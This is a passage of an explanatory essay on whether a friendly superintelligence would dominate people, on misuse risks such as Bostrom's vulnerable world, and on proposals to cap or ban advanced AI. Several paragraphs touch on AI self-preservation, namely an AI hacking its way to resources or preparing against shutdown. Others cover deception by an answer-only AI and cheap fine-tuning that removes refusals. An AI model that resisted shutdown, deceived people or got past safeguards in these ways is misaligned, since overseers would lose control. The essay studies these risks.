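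The second premise depends on Pettit's definition of freedom, which many philosophers reject. Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer say that "domination" is only an obscure way of describing how secure people are from interference. On their view, a superintelligence that was almost certain never to interfere would hardly reduce anyone's freedom. Niko Kolodny, whose theory Pettit disputes, thinks the main evil is ranking below another person. Only human beings can stand in that relation, so no one could rank below a superintelligence in Kolodny's sense.

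The example of the kind slave owner gives Pettit's view much of its appeal, but it may not apply to AI. A real slave owner can lose his temper, go bankrupt or die and leave his slaves to a cruel son. We cannot easily tell how much of our objection to him would remain if none of this could happen. Some of it probably would, because most adults would resent needing permission to marry even if they knew they would always get it.

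### Whether superintelligence implies uncontrollable power

The third premise requires that a friendly superintelligence could interfere in people's lives without their being able to control it. The usual definition of superintelligence, which Sparrow takes from Nick Bostrom, covers how well a system thinks, not how much power it has. Sparrow says it is "an article of faith" among writers on the subject that such a system could defeat any attempt to restrain it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales treats as a separate question what would have to be true for people to lose power if AI gained it. So the harm follows by definition from uncontrollable power, but a superintelligence would cause it only if nobody could control the system.

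Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives reasons to think that nobody could be free under a benevolent superintelligence. A central bank is independent and knows far more about money than most voters, but legislators can follow its explanations well enough to judge them, and can change its mandate. People might be unable to follow a superintelligence's reasons even if they could read every step. They could not safely judge it by its results either, because it could influence the statistics they used. A legal right to overrule it would be of little use if they could not tell when to use it or enforce their decision. People can remedy domination by an ordinary institution by reforming it, but Rost argues that reform would not work here because the gap in ability is itself the source of the domination.

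Rost argues that theories of government written for human beings are not rigged to condemn anything much cleverer, because the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. That seems fair. But Rost also thinks political theory has yet to work out what it would mean to contest a far more capable ruler, which is a reason for caution about Sparrow's conclusion as well as about the AI.

### The parallel with God

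Luck's main objection is that Sparrow's argument proves too much, because it seems to apply just as well to God as to a friendly superintelligence. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, from which Swinburne infers that God is perfectly good. Such a God could intervene in anyone's life without asking, and people could not overthrow God and could hardly look God in the eye as an equal. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should hope that God does not exist, yet many people, including some nonbelievers, hope that God does.

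Sparrow could accept this. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for one, has written that he hopes there is no God. It would not help Sparrow to reply that God is good by definition, whereas engineers might fail to make an AI good. That is a worry about risk, and his argument was supposed to show that even a successful friendly AI would be bad for us. It also doesn't help much that people can decide whether to build an AI but not whether God exists, because that affects what they should do, not whether having such a ruler is bad. The parallel is therefore a difficulty for anyone who would welcome a perfectly good God but not a perfectly good machine.

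Luck himself rejects the first premise, that we should want to be free, at least if that means as free as possible. He describes two futures. In the first, people have a superintelligence that cannot act against their interests. Its inventions make them rich and decadent, and to protect their luxury they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. The second future is the same, except that the AI can act against people's interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second is plainly better, even though its AI dominates humanity.

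Most readers will agree with him about the futures, but his example supports a weaker conclusion than he needs. The aliens' freedom counts too, and people who could exterminate them would be dominating them. An AI that could do nothing except prevent such atrocities would protect far more freedom than it took away. This supports having something like a police force, not a ruler that could interfere in anything it liked. But any AI strong enough to stop all of humanity might be hard to confine to that task.

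Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents dominate their children and should be able to, because removing all their arbitrary power would destroy the care and intimacy that children need. Luck's point is only that domination is sometimes worth accepting, not that adults are like children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument by saying that family life can be very good on the whole while the parents' unchecked power remains a bad part of it, and that laws giving children rights made it better. Children also grow out of their parents' care, whereas people under a superintelligence would stay in its care permanently.

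Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with a ruler that interferes only when it is right to do so. He doubts that a friendly AI would be such a ruler, and says only that he would hope not to begrudge its existence if it were. But people would have to recognise the right kind of AI before they built it, because they could not correct a mistake afterwards.

The two philosophers disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Sparrow allows that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets, though the benefits would have to be "spectacular". So both treat freedom as one good among others, but they differ over how much it matters. Someone dying of cancer might accept a kind master who could cure her, and someone already living under a cruel dictator has less freedom to lose. Sparrow has identified a serious loss, but whether it justifies a halt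 depends on what people would gain from a superintelligence, and on whether less powerful AI could provide most of it.

### An AI that only carries out human decisions

Sparrow considers whether an AI could serve as an executive instead of a legislature. People would deliberate and decide, and the AI would find the most efficient way to do what they wanted. He accepts that AI can often be used like this, but objects that a superintelligence would obey only as long as it wanted to, so people would still depend on its will.

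Engineers might therefore try to build a superintelligence that could never want to disobey. Sparrow distinguishes an AI that will never want to harm people from one that cannot want to. The first still dominates them, since it could harm them if it changed its mind. The second might leave them free, but he doubts that anyone could build it. He also warns that making an AI's motives permanent would make any mistake in them permanent, and he wonders whether an AI with such limits would count as an agent. Luck has a good answer to this last doubt, which is that a decent person cannot bring herself to want to torture a child for fun, yet she is still an agent.

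However, an inability to want to harm people isn't enough to meet Sparrow's standard. Such an AI might forbid mountain climbing because climbers die, which would make it the sort of benevolent dictator he objects to. The AI would also have to be unable to want to overrule people's decisions, even when it thought that would be good for them. It would then resemble Bob with the key and would not dominate the people who instructed it.

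Rost sees three ways to get a superintelligence that accepts correction. It might sincerely value being corrected, but this would require solving the alignment problem. It might be built so that it cannot resist, but nobody has shown how to do this for such a capable system. Or it might be too weak to resist, but then it would hardly be a superintelligence. A fourth possibility is that it would decide to accept correction because it valued people's trust. Under Pettit's theory, people would then depend on its continuing to reach that conclusion.

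Making a superintelligence obedient also has drawbacks. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes a trade-off between the two kinds of design. Traits we admire in people, such as self-confidence and the pursuit of excellence, would give a very capable AI more autonomy and more potential to control us. Designing it to comply with human authorities would leave people with more control but make it easier to push into unsafe behaviour. An obedient superintelligence would have carried out the attack in Luck's first future. It would also give great power to whoever issued its orders, and they might use it to dominate everyone else.

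### Several superintelligences, or one that cannot act

Suppose instead that a hundred superintelligences of roughly equal strength share the world. Each could overpower any person, but the other ninety-nine could stop it. Similarly, a boxer could beat up most of his neighbours, but he does not dominate them if the police would arrest him for it. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks that a population of AIs could contain a rogue member if attack were no easier than defence and enough of the others were friendly. Engineers could also learn from the faults of the first system when they built the next.

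But the neighbours have some control over the police, and nobody would control the ninety-nine. If several kind masters protect a slave from a cruel one, the slave still has masters. Rost likewise thinks that AIs checking one another could solve the problem of relying on a single system, but lists domination as a separate problem that better institutions alone would not fix. Beren also shares Mohseni's worry that competition might favour AIs that devoted no resources to people.

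Pettit denies that strangers dominate someone merely because they could gang up on her. They dominate her only if each knows that the others would back him, as when the customers of a café all know that they share a hostility to a visitor's race. A hundred AIs without such an understanding might therefore not dominate people as a group, but superintelligences could presumably reach one very quickly.

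The argument does not apply to a superintelligence with no power to act, because it would lack the capacity to interfere. But it would be hard to keep it powerless and still get any use out of it. Pettit counts deception as interference, so an AI that only answered questions could still dominate people who had to rely on its answers. Legislatures might also, as Rost warns, hand it one area of policy after another because it did so well in the last, and each vote could be democratic. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that people probably could not withhold power from a superintelligence for long, since it might hack its way to resources or prepare in advance for attempts to shut it down.

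Some uses would be much safer than others. A sealed system that produced only mathematical proofs, each checked by a simple program, would have little opportunity to mislead anyone. But confining a superintelligence to such tasks would mean giving up most of what its developers wanted it for.

### Which kinds of AI the argument covers

Some philosophers think AI already dominates people. Maas (2025), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that people's basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems that nobody can hold to account. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination, republican theorists usually hold that only agents can dominate, though the agent may be a group. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan and she cannot appeal, the bank, rather than its software, has power over her. Maas blames ineffective regulation, which a legislature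 could improve, so this harm is not intrinsic to the technology.

Sparrow's argument also does not count against AI merely because it replaces workers. An insurer's AI agents may take every job in the claims department, but the company can switch them off and a court can reverse their decisions. Similarly, AGI that did all the work in a country would not itself dominate people if they could still correct it and shut it down, though its owners might dominate everyone else.

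Sparrow's reasoning would apply to any AI too powerful for people to control, and systems might become that powerful without being superintelligent. Millions of AI agents of roughly human ability that ran the army, the police and the electricity grid could be as hard to stop as a single superintelligence. A pause to make such AI friendlier would not answer his objection. A pause could help only if researchers used it to find a way for people to stay in control.

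## Dangerous abilities that an aligned AI gives its users

If engineers solve Sparrow's problem and build a superintelligence that does exactly what its user wants, some user will eventually want to use it to kill a great many people. An obedient system makes such deliberate misuse easier. This danger differs from Aguirre's worry about permitted uses, which was that companies would replace staff without misusing anything.

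The scientist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the basic danger is the power superintelligence confers, whether or not people control it. He thinks too much of the debate has been about loss of control. People who find loss of control implausible tend to dismiss the whole danger, and many who take it seriously work on alignment, which leaves the power in place.

Nielsen starts from the claim that deep knowledge of the world can be used for good or ill. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons, and he thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the dangers. Developers can train an AI to refuse dangerous requests, but people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal, and armies will set different limits from companies. Removing the refusals can also be cheap. Nielsen cites researchers who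 spent a few hundred dollars on extra training to make a freely available model far more helpful with dangerous requests.

Nielsen also thinks alignment work brings superintelligence closer. One of the main alignment methods, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, made chatbots polite enough to sell, and the success of ChatGPT then drew enormous sums into the race to build more powerful systems. This seems plausible, though nobody can say how much later the race would have started otherwise. Nielsen accepts that a superintelligence would need to be aligned, but he argues that companies will pay for alignment anyway because customers want it, so an additional researcher would usually do more good by working on governance or defences.

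### Bostrom's urn

How dangerous this power would be depends on what there is to discover. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than care.

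His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He thinks the present world is vulnerable because governments cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

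Suppose anyone could make a city-destroying weapon from common materials. Keeping the method secret would not work for long, because other people would rediscover it. Governments could not remove the materials from circulation, and the threat of prison would not deter someone who was ready to die. The expected number of successful attacks would be

n = N × r × (1 − s)

where N is the number of people who could make the weapon, r is the fraction who would use it, and s is the share of them whom the police stop in time. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be impossible to deter. With 8 billion people, that means at least 8,000 attackers. If the police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 would still succeed. To expect fewer than one success, the police would have to stop about 99.99 per cent. Ordinary law enforcement cannot do this, because it relies heavily on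 catching people afterwards and deterring others.

Bostrom considers preventing attacks by having everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings for signs of an attack. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He deliberately leaves aside the drawbacks, which are serious. A government could use the same system to intercept every protester, so people would lose much of the leverage that protects their other rights.

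Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen uses a more extreme version, in which the destructive technology is also cheap and easy to make, and suspects it is true. He says that an acquaintance he greatly respects considers it extremely unlikely, and that neither of them can prove it.

### Alignment methods that make misuse easier

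An AI with its own goals might seize power, and an AI that follows instructions might help a person seize it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine how far reducing the first danger increases the second. They use "AGI" to mean systems that are better than people at virtually all intellectual work. They argue that the worst kinds of misuse require some alignment, because nobody can carry out a long and complicated plan with an AI that behaves unpredictably.

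The table gives their view of the main methods.

| Method | What it does | Likely effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Trains the AI on ratings of its answers by people or another AI | Raises the risk, because the AI becomes more useful for dangerous tasks too |
| Representation engineering | Changes activity inside the network, for example to make the AI more honest | Raises the risk, because the same technique can make it less honest |
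| Corrigibility | Makes the AI accept correction from people | Raises the risk, because people with bad aims can redirect it |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable when users try to trick the AI | May not raise the risk |
| AI control | Limits the harm an AI can do even if it is misaligned | May not raise the risk |

These are judgements, not measurements, of how people could use each method. Learning from feedback also teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which partly offsets the danger, but a little further training can undo this. A perfectly robust system would be hard to redirect if its developers had given it bad goals.

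A user's access to a model matters as much as the method they use to get around its refusals. Anyone who can type a request can try to trick the model into answering it. Retraining the model requires more access, and changing its internal activity requires its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A company that publishes the weights gives everyone the access needed for all three.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the trade-off arises in practice, not from the meaning of alignment. An AI could in principle serve everyone's interests and resist anyone who tried to turn it against others, but whoever held its weights could probably retrain it. Both authors favour measures that could reduce both dangers, such as independent testing and less competition between developers, and do not recommend giving up on alignment.

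### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue that safety measures might make a catastrophe worse even if nobody misuses them. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall eventually. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. If she gets it, she falls from higher up and dies instead of breaking a few bones.

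The same reasoning applies to AI if four assumptions hold:

1. A serious failure will happen. One of their definitions is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

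The first assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the harm from a failure doubles every year, so that a failure after three years does 8 units of harm and one after six years does 64. If safety work only delays the failure from year three to year six, it makes the harm eight times as great. If it also has a chance p of preventing failure altogether, the expected harm is 64 × (1 − p), which is less than the original 8 only if p exceeds 87.5 per cent.

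Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety could become so reliable. Every safeguard depends on fallible people or devices, and protecting something takes precision that damaging it does not. Even if safety and danger grew equally fast, a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI was powerful enough.

However, the comparison with climbing fails after the first fall. Going without chalk helps the climber only if, after falling, she gives up or starts again from the ground. An AI company that suffers a small disaster will probably repair its system and carry on from where it left off. The large failure may then still happen, and people will have suffered the small one as well. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their conclusion is less clear if a catastrophe is coming whatever anyone does.

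The third assumption is also false for some safety measures. A LessWrong post, *AI Safety a Climb to Armageddon*, objects that some safety advocates mainly want a halt to development, which would not help AI become more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that, in their climbing analogy, handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea because they would slow a fall as well as make climbing easier. Their argument therefore counts mainly against safety work that makes stronger systems easier to build and does little to limit the damage when one fails.

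### Restricted access and defences built first

The most obvious way to prevent misuse is to restrict access. A company can keep its model on its own servers, check who its customers are and block dangerous requests. Access becomes harder to restrict as more organisations learn to build equally capable models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing needed to train GPT-3, an early language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3 used.

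The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Limits on AI chips might create a similar bottleneck for new systems, but people would still have the models they had already downloaded.

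Restricting access can still give people time to adapt. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when an ability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely available, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that using these buffers well is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop the abilities from spreading.

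One way to use the time is to build defences first. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, such as systems that detect disease outbreaks early. The order matters even if people eventually invent both kinds. But companies tend to underinvest in protection that also benefits people who don't pay for it. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) suggests that governments could consider a tax on dangerous AI, like a carbon tax.

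Bernardi and colleagues want societies to adapt more broadly, and distinguish three points at which people can intervene. Suppose criminals use AI to write emails that trick a hospital's staff into revealing passwords. The hospital could make staff contact details harder to find, so that fewer emails arrive. It could train staff to recognise the emails and limit who can open sensitive systems, so that fewer attacks succeed. It could also keep backup systems, so that a successful attack does less harm to patients. These measures leave useful AI available to everyone else. They work best against harms that a society can survive and learn from, and would be much less useful against a black ball.

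### Whether defence can keep pace with attack

How serious this harm is depends on whether defence can keep pace with attack by means people would accept. Fire is an encouraging example, because anyone can start one for almost nothing and societies still manage the danger. Nielsen cites an estimate that fire cost the United States about 1.9 per cent of its output in 2014, with $273 billion spent on protection and $55 billion lost in damage. A country could afford one more danger like that, but ten would take nearly a fifth of its output. Even cheap defences can be intrusive, as with the surveillance Bostrom describes.

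Most of the evidence so far is about attack. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two 2024 studies of planning for a biological attack. People who had a language model as well as the internet did not produce significantly more workable plans than people with the internet alone. By 2025, however, OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting evidence that newer models gave some help. Most people also lack the equipment and practical skill to carry out such a plan. But a superintelligence could supply much of the skill, and if it controlled robots it might do the work itself. As of 2025, no leading company had managed to prevent users from getting round its safeguards.

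Defenders' main advantage is that they can get the best systems first. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that widely available AI may lag behind the leading systems, so defenders could use the leading systems to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. A lag of a few months might be long enough to protect software that updates itself, but far too short to replace the old control systems of a country's waterworks. Nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage if both had superintelligence.

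### AI, dangerous knowledge or open access

If a black ball exists, the danger comes from the knowledge itself, however people find it. Human scientists might discover it without AI, and once the method was public, switching off every AI would not remove the danger. AI makes the problem more urgent because it might find in a few years what people would have found only after centuries, or never.

Dangerous knowledge does harm only under certain conditions. Nielsen imagines a planet that is covered in flammable metal dust but has an atmosphere that normally prevents fires. Its inhabitants might not suspect that fire was possible until they understood enough chemistry to start one, and that fire could then spread across the planet. The same chemistry is much less dangerous on Earth. People can sometimes change the conditions, for example by making vaccines before a disease spreads.

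Other kinds of misuse depend on continued help from AI, because the attacker lacks the necessary skill. The harm from these comes mainly from open access. A few supervised institutions could use a superintelligence to develop medicines and defences without giving every customer the means to commit mass murder. Restricting access in this way seems feasible while few organisations can build a superintelligence, so the harm is not intrinsic to AI in the strict sense. If anyone could run an unrestricted superintelligence, the harm would be close to intrinsic, because a single failure of defence could be catastrophic.

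Restricting access gives the people who keep it enormous power over everyone else, and it would not help people who lose their jobs. Not building superintelligence would avoid the misuse and this concentration of power, but it would only delay dangerous discoveries that people could make without superintelligence. The delay would be most valuable if defences took years to build and developers could keep their strongest systems out of general use for only a few months.

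## Proposals not to build the most advanced AI

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called on people to give up some technologies before anyone had developed them. His essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* dealt with intelligent robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, whose products he feared might one day copy themselves. He called this relinquishment, and cited as one precedent the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that relinquishing whole fields would take a totalitarian government, and that it made more sense to forbid only the most dangerous uses.

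Most later proposals would restrict only the most capable AI, and many would merely delay it. In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). The bill it announces, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI.

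### Aguirre's limits on compute and autonomy

Aguirre would restrict AI partly through its hardware. Anyone can copy a program, but training and running the strongest AI takes very large numbers of specialised chips. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch these chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of them.

He would start with two limits, which governments could adjust. The total compute going into a model could not exceed 10²⁷ operations, and no system could run at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. By his rough conversion, about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips perform 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the speed limit would allow a single system to use about 100,000 of them.

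The chips would help enforce the limits. Each can hold a secret key for signing messages, which lets a regulator identify it. A chip that returns a signed reply within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the computer that sent the request, because no signal travels faster than light. A regulator could also license a fixed amount of computation at a time, after which the chip would stop until it received a new licence. Several governments could share control of the licences, so that none could switch the chips on alone.

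Aguirre accepts that limits on compute are a blunt tool, and would deal with AGI mainly through liability and licensing. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm its product causes even if it was not careless. He would apply this rule to AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. A company could escape strict liability by showing that its system lacked one of the three properties or was reliably controllable. A self-driving car, for example, acts on its own but lacks generality because it can only drive. Aguirre expects that companies would then decide not to build full AGI until they could control it.

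### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose much lower limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think developers are not on track to align superintelligence before building it. Their treaty would begin with the United States and China and then bring in as many other countries as possible. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, but not for smaller ones. The treaty would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

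Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. By Aguirre's conversion, 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so 16 chips kept in secret would need roughly two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations.

The treaty would also restrict research. Better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less compute, so a limit on compute alone would gradually lose its effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for inspectors to interview. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would also help detect violations. If a country openly built superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting the project.

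### The Sanders and Casar bill

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office.

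Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence broadly enough to include most of what other writers call AGI. The definition covers any AI that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so, as well as AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new cabinet-level agency would supervise the destruction of forbidden systems. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies that did so would face a "corporate death penalty".

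Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the bill's support was unclear and its full text was not yet public. Congress had not passed it by early December. In November, Reason magazine argued that the bill would criminalise AI already in use. That is plausible, given how much the best models of 2026 can do. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

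### OpenAI's capability limits

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made a much looser proposal on 30 November 2026. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

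The two men write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. They also accept part of Robert Sparrow's case against friendly AI. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

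OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. If a model gives the words (or parts of words) that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4 on those two words, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. An agreed limit would set a minimum perplexity that no company's model could go below without proof of safeguards.

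Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measures but pointed out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training. A later stage, reinforcement learning, teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

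### A pause or a lasting limit

Suppose governments stop AGI for twenty years, and researchers use the time to learn how to make it reliably obedient. When the governments lift the ban, the insurer from the beginning of this argument replaces its claims staff with AI agents that do exactly what it wants. The ban delayed the replacement by twenty years but did not prevent it. If a harm occurs even when AI is safe and obedient, making AI safe cannot be the condition for ending the ban.

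A pause can prevent harms that come from the speed of AI development or from present institutions. Twenty years is long enough to build a public wealth fund, rewrite the tax code and design police AI that obeys the courts. A pause would not help people who want their work to be necessary, and it would not answer Sparrow's objection to a friendly superintelligence. Only a limit that stays in force after engineers solve alignment would prevent the harms in those two cases.

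By this standard, most of the proposals are pauses. Scher and colleagues signal this with the word "premature" in their title, although they expect their halt might last for decades. Aguirre says people may still choose to create controllable AGI, or even to let machines run the world, once they understand the technology and have discussed it globally. The Sanders and Casar bill comes closest to a lasting limit because its ban on superintelligence has no end date, although a later Congress could repeal it.

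The conditions for ending a pause can turn it into a lasting limit. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might also require a solution to unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the restrictions. If unemployment is intrinsic to AGI, nobody could meet that condition, and the pause would continue indefinitely. A public statement from late 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, likewise calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is both a scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", which the public could withhold indefinitely.

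### Systems below the limits that could replace workers

Preventing superintelligence would not necessarily prevent mass unemployment, because an AI only needs to work as well as people do to take their jobs. The table shows what each proposal would leave legal.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | When the restriction could end | Legal AI that might still replace workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Very large or fast models, and uncontrolled AGI | When people can control AGI and agree to build it | Many separate systems below the limits |
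| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | When the risks are no longer catastrophic | Existing models and specialised systems |
| Sanders and Casar | AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks | When Congress repeals it | Specialised systems |
| OpenAI | AI too far beyond human ability | In stages, as safeguards improve | AI of roughly human ability |

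Aguirre's speed limit is far too high to protect jobs. Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. A system running at 10²⁰ operations per second could therefore do the work of 100 to 10,000 brains if it used compute as efficiently as they do, and a company could run as many such systems as it could afford. Aguirre says that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society.

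His liability rule would not close this gap. Courts make companies pay for injuries, but an insurer that lawfully replaces its staff has not injured them in the legal sense. A developer that had proved its AGI controllable would also qualify for the exemption. That proof would leave the claims staff worse off, because it would remove the main legal reason not to sell the system.

Specialised systems raise a harder problem, since three of the four proposals would deliberately allow them. Systems for driving, translation and handling claims are each narrow, but if companies built one for every occupation, together they could replace nearly as many people as AGI would. This would probably take much longer, because engineers would have to build a separate system for each kind of work. People would also keep an advantage in new jobs until someone built systems for those.

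A ban on general systems might therefore preserve the conditions under which workers have benefited from earlier machines. In the hypothetical economy of designers and drivers, wages were five times as high while people still made the deliveries. But the ban could keep wages that high only if it also stopped a specialised system from taking over the deliveries.

Restrepo's model implies that limiting the world's total compute would do more for the labour share than limiting each model. None of the four proposals limits the total. The treaty would track chips and restrict what people do with them, but factories could keep making them.

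### The argument from consent

Some opponents of AGI argue that, whether or not its effects are good, a company should not build it because doing so would change the lives of billions of people who never agreed to it. If the system is misaligned, everyone shares the risk of dying, even though the company's owners would have taken most of the profit had it gone well. If it is aligned, it serves the values of particular people, who gain an enormous advantage over everyone else. People with other values would then have good reason to regard the launch of AGI as an act of aggression, and governments with nuclear weapons might respond to it as one.

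The most obvious reply is that, by the same argument, the industrial revolution should not have happened. Nobody asked hand weavers to consent to the power loom, yet most people are now much better off because of it. Critics add that a free society normally lets people build and sell what they like as long as they obey the law. They also argue that competing companies would offer AGI that served its customers, because customers would prefer it to AGI that served only its maker. On this view, inventing AGI is no more an act of aggression than inventing the aeroplane was, and the aggression begins only when someone builds an army of robots.

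Much of this disagreement is about speed. If one company or country could go from AGI to overwhelming power within months, competitors would have no time to offer an alternative, and the comparison with aggression would be fair. If dozens of developers improved their systems gradually, AGI would be more like other disruptive technologies.

Critics also say that people who dislike AGI could choose not to use it, as the Amish choose not to own cars. This reply is weak where jobs are concerned, because a translator who refuses to use AI still loses her customers to it. But she has no general right to keep her customers when someone offers them a better service, and most people would not want a law that gave every worker that right.

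A worldwide ban on AGI also raises a problem of consent. It would bind people who want AGI, including patients hoping for cures, and most of them would have had no more say than the translator. The argument from consent best supports a public decision, made through legislatures and treaties rather than by a few companies, and that decision could go either way. If people knowingly voted for AGI, the objection about consent would be much weaker, even though the jobs would still disappear.

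### Cloning, gene editing and biological weapons

People have refrained from using some powerful technologies for a long time. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody is known to have cloned a person, and many countries forbid it. At first the main objection was safety, because most cloned animals died. Many people also think it is wrong to make a copy of someone, so better techniques would not make cloning acceptable to them. The bans on human cloning are therefore a closer precedent for a lasting limit than biologists' 1974 moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments, which they largely ended the next year after agreeing on safety rules.

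The restraint on editing human embryos has been less complete. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The norm against such editing survived, partly because one violation affected only a few children.

The violations were much larger with biological weapons. The treaty banning them came into force in 1975 without provision for inspections. The Soviet Union had signed it, but secretly ran a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Most other countries did not develop biological weapons, probably partly because such weapons are hard to aim and can infect the side that uses them.

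More money is at stake with AI than with any of these. Aguirre notes that companies hope to capture a significant part of the world's $100 trillion in yearly output by automating labour. The founders of Mechanize object that cloning offered nothing comparable. Aguirre's military example is that armies have not created cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though they probably could. But he points out that armies chose not to, and that the record of preventing great powers from developing something they badly want "isn't great".

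A ban on building the most advanced AI would be easier to verify than a ban on biological weapons. A biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory, but a large data centre is hard to disguise because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.

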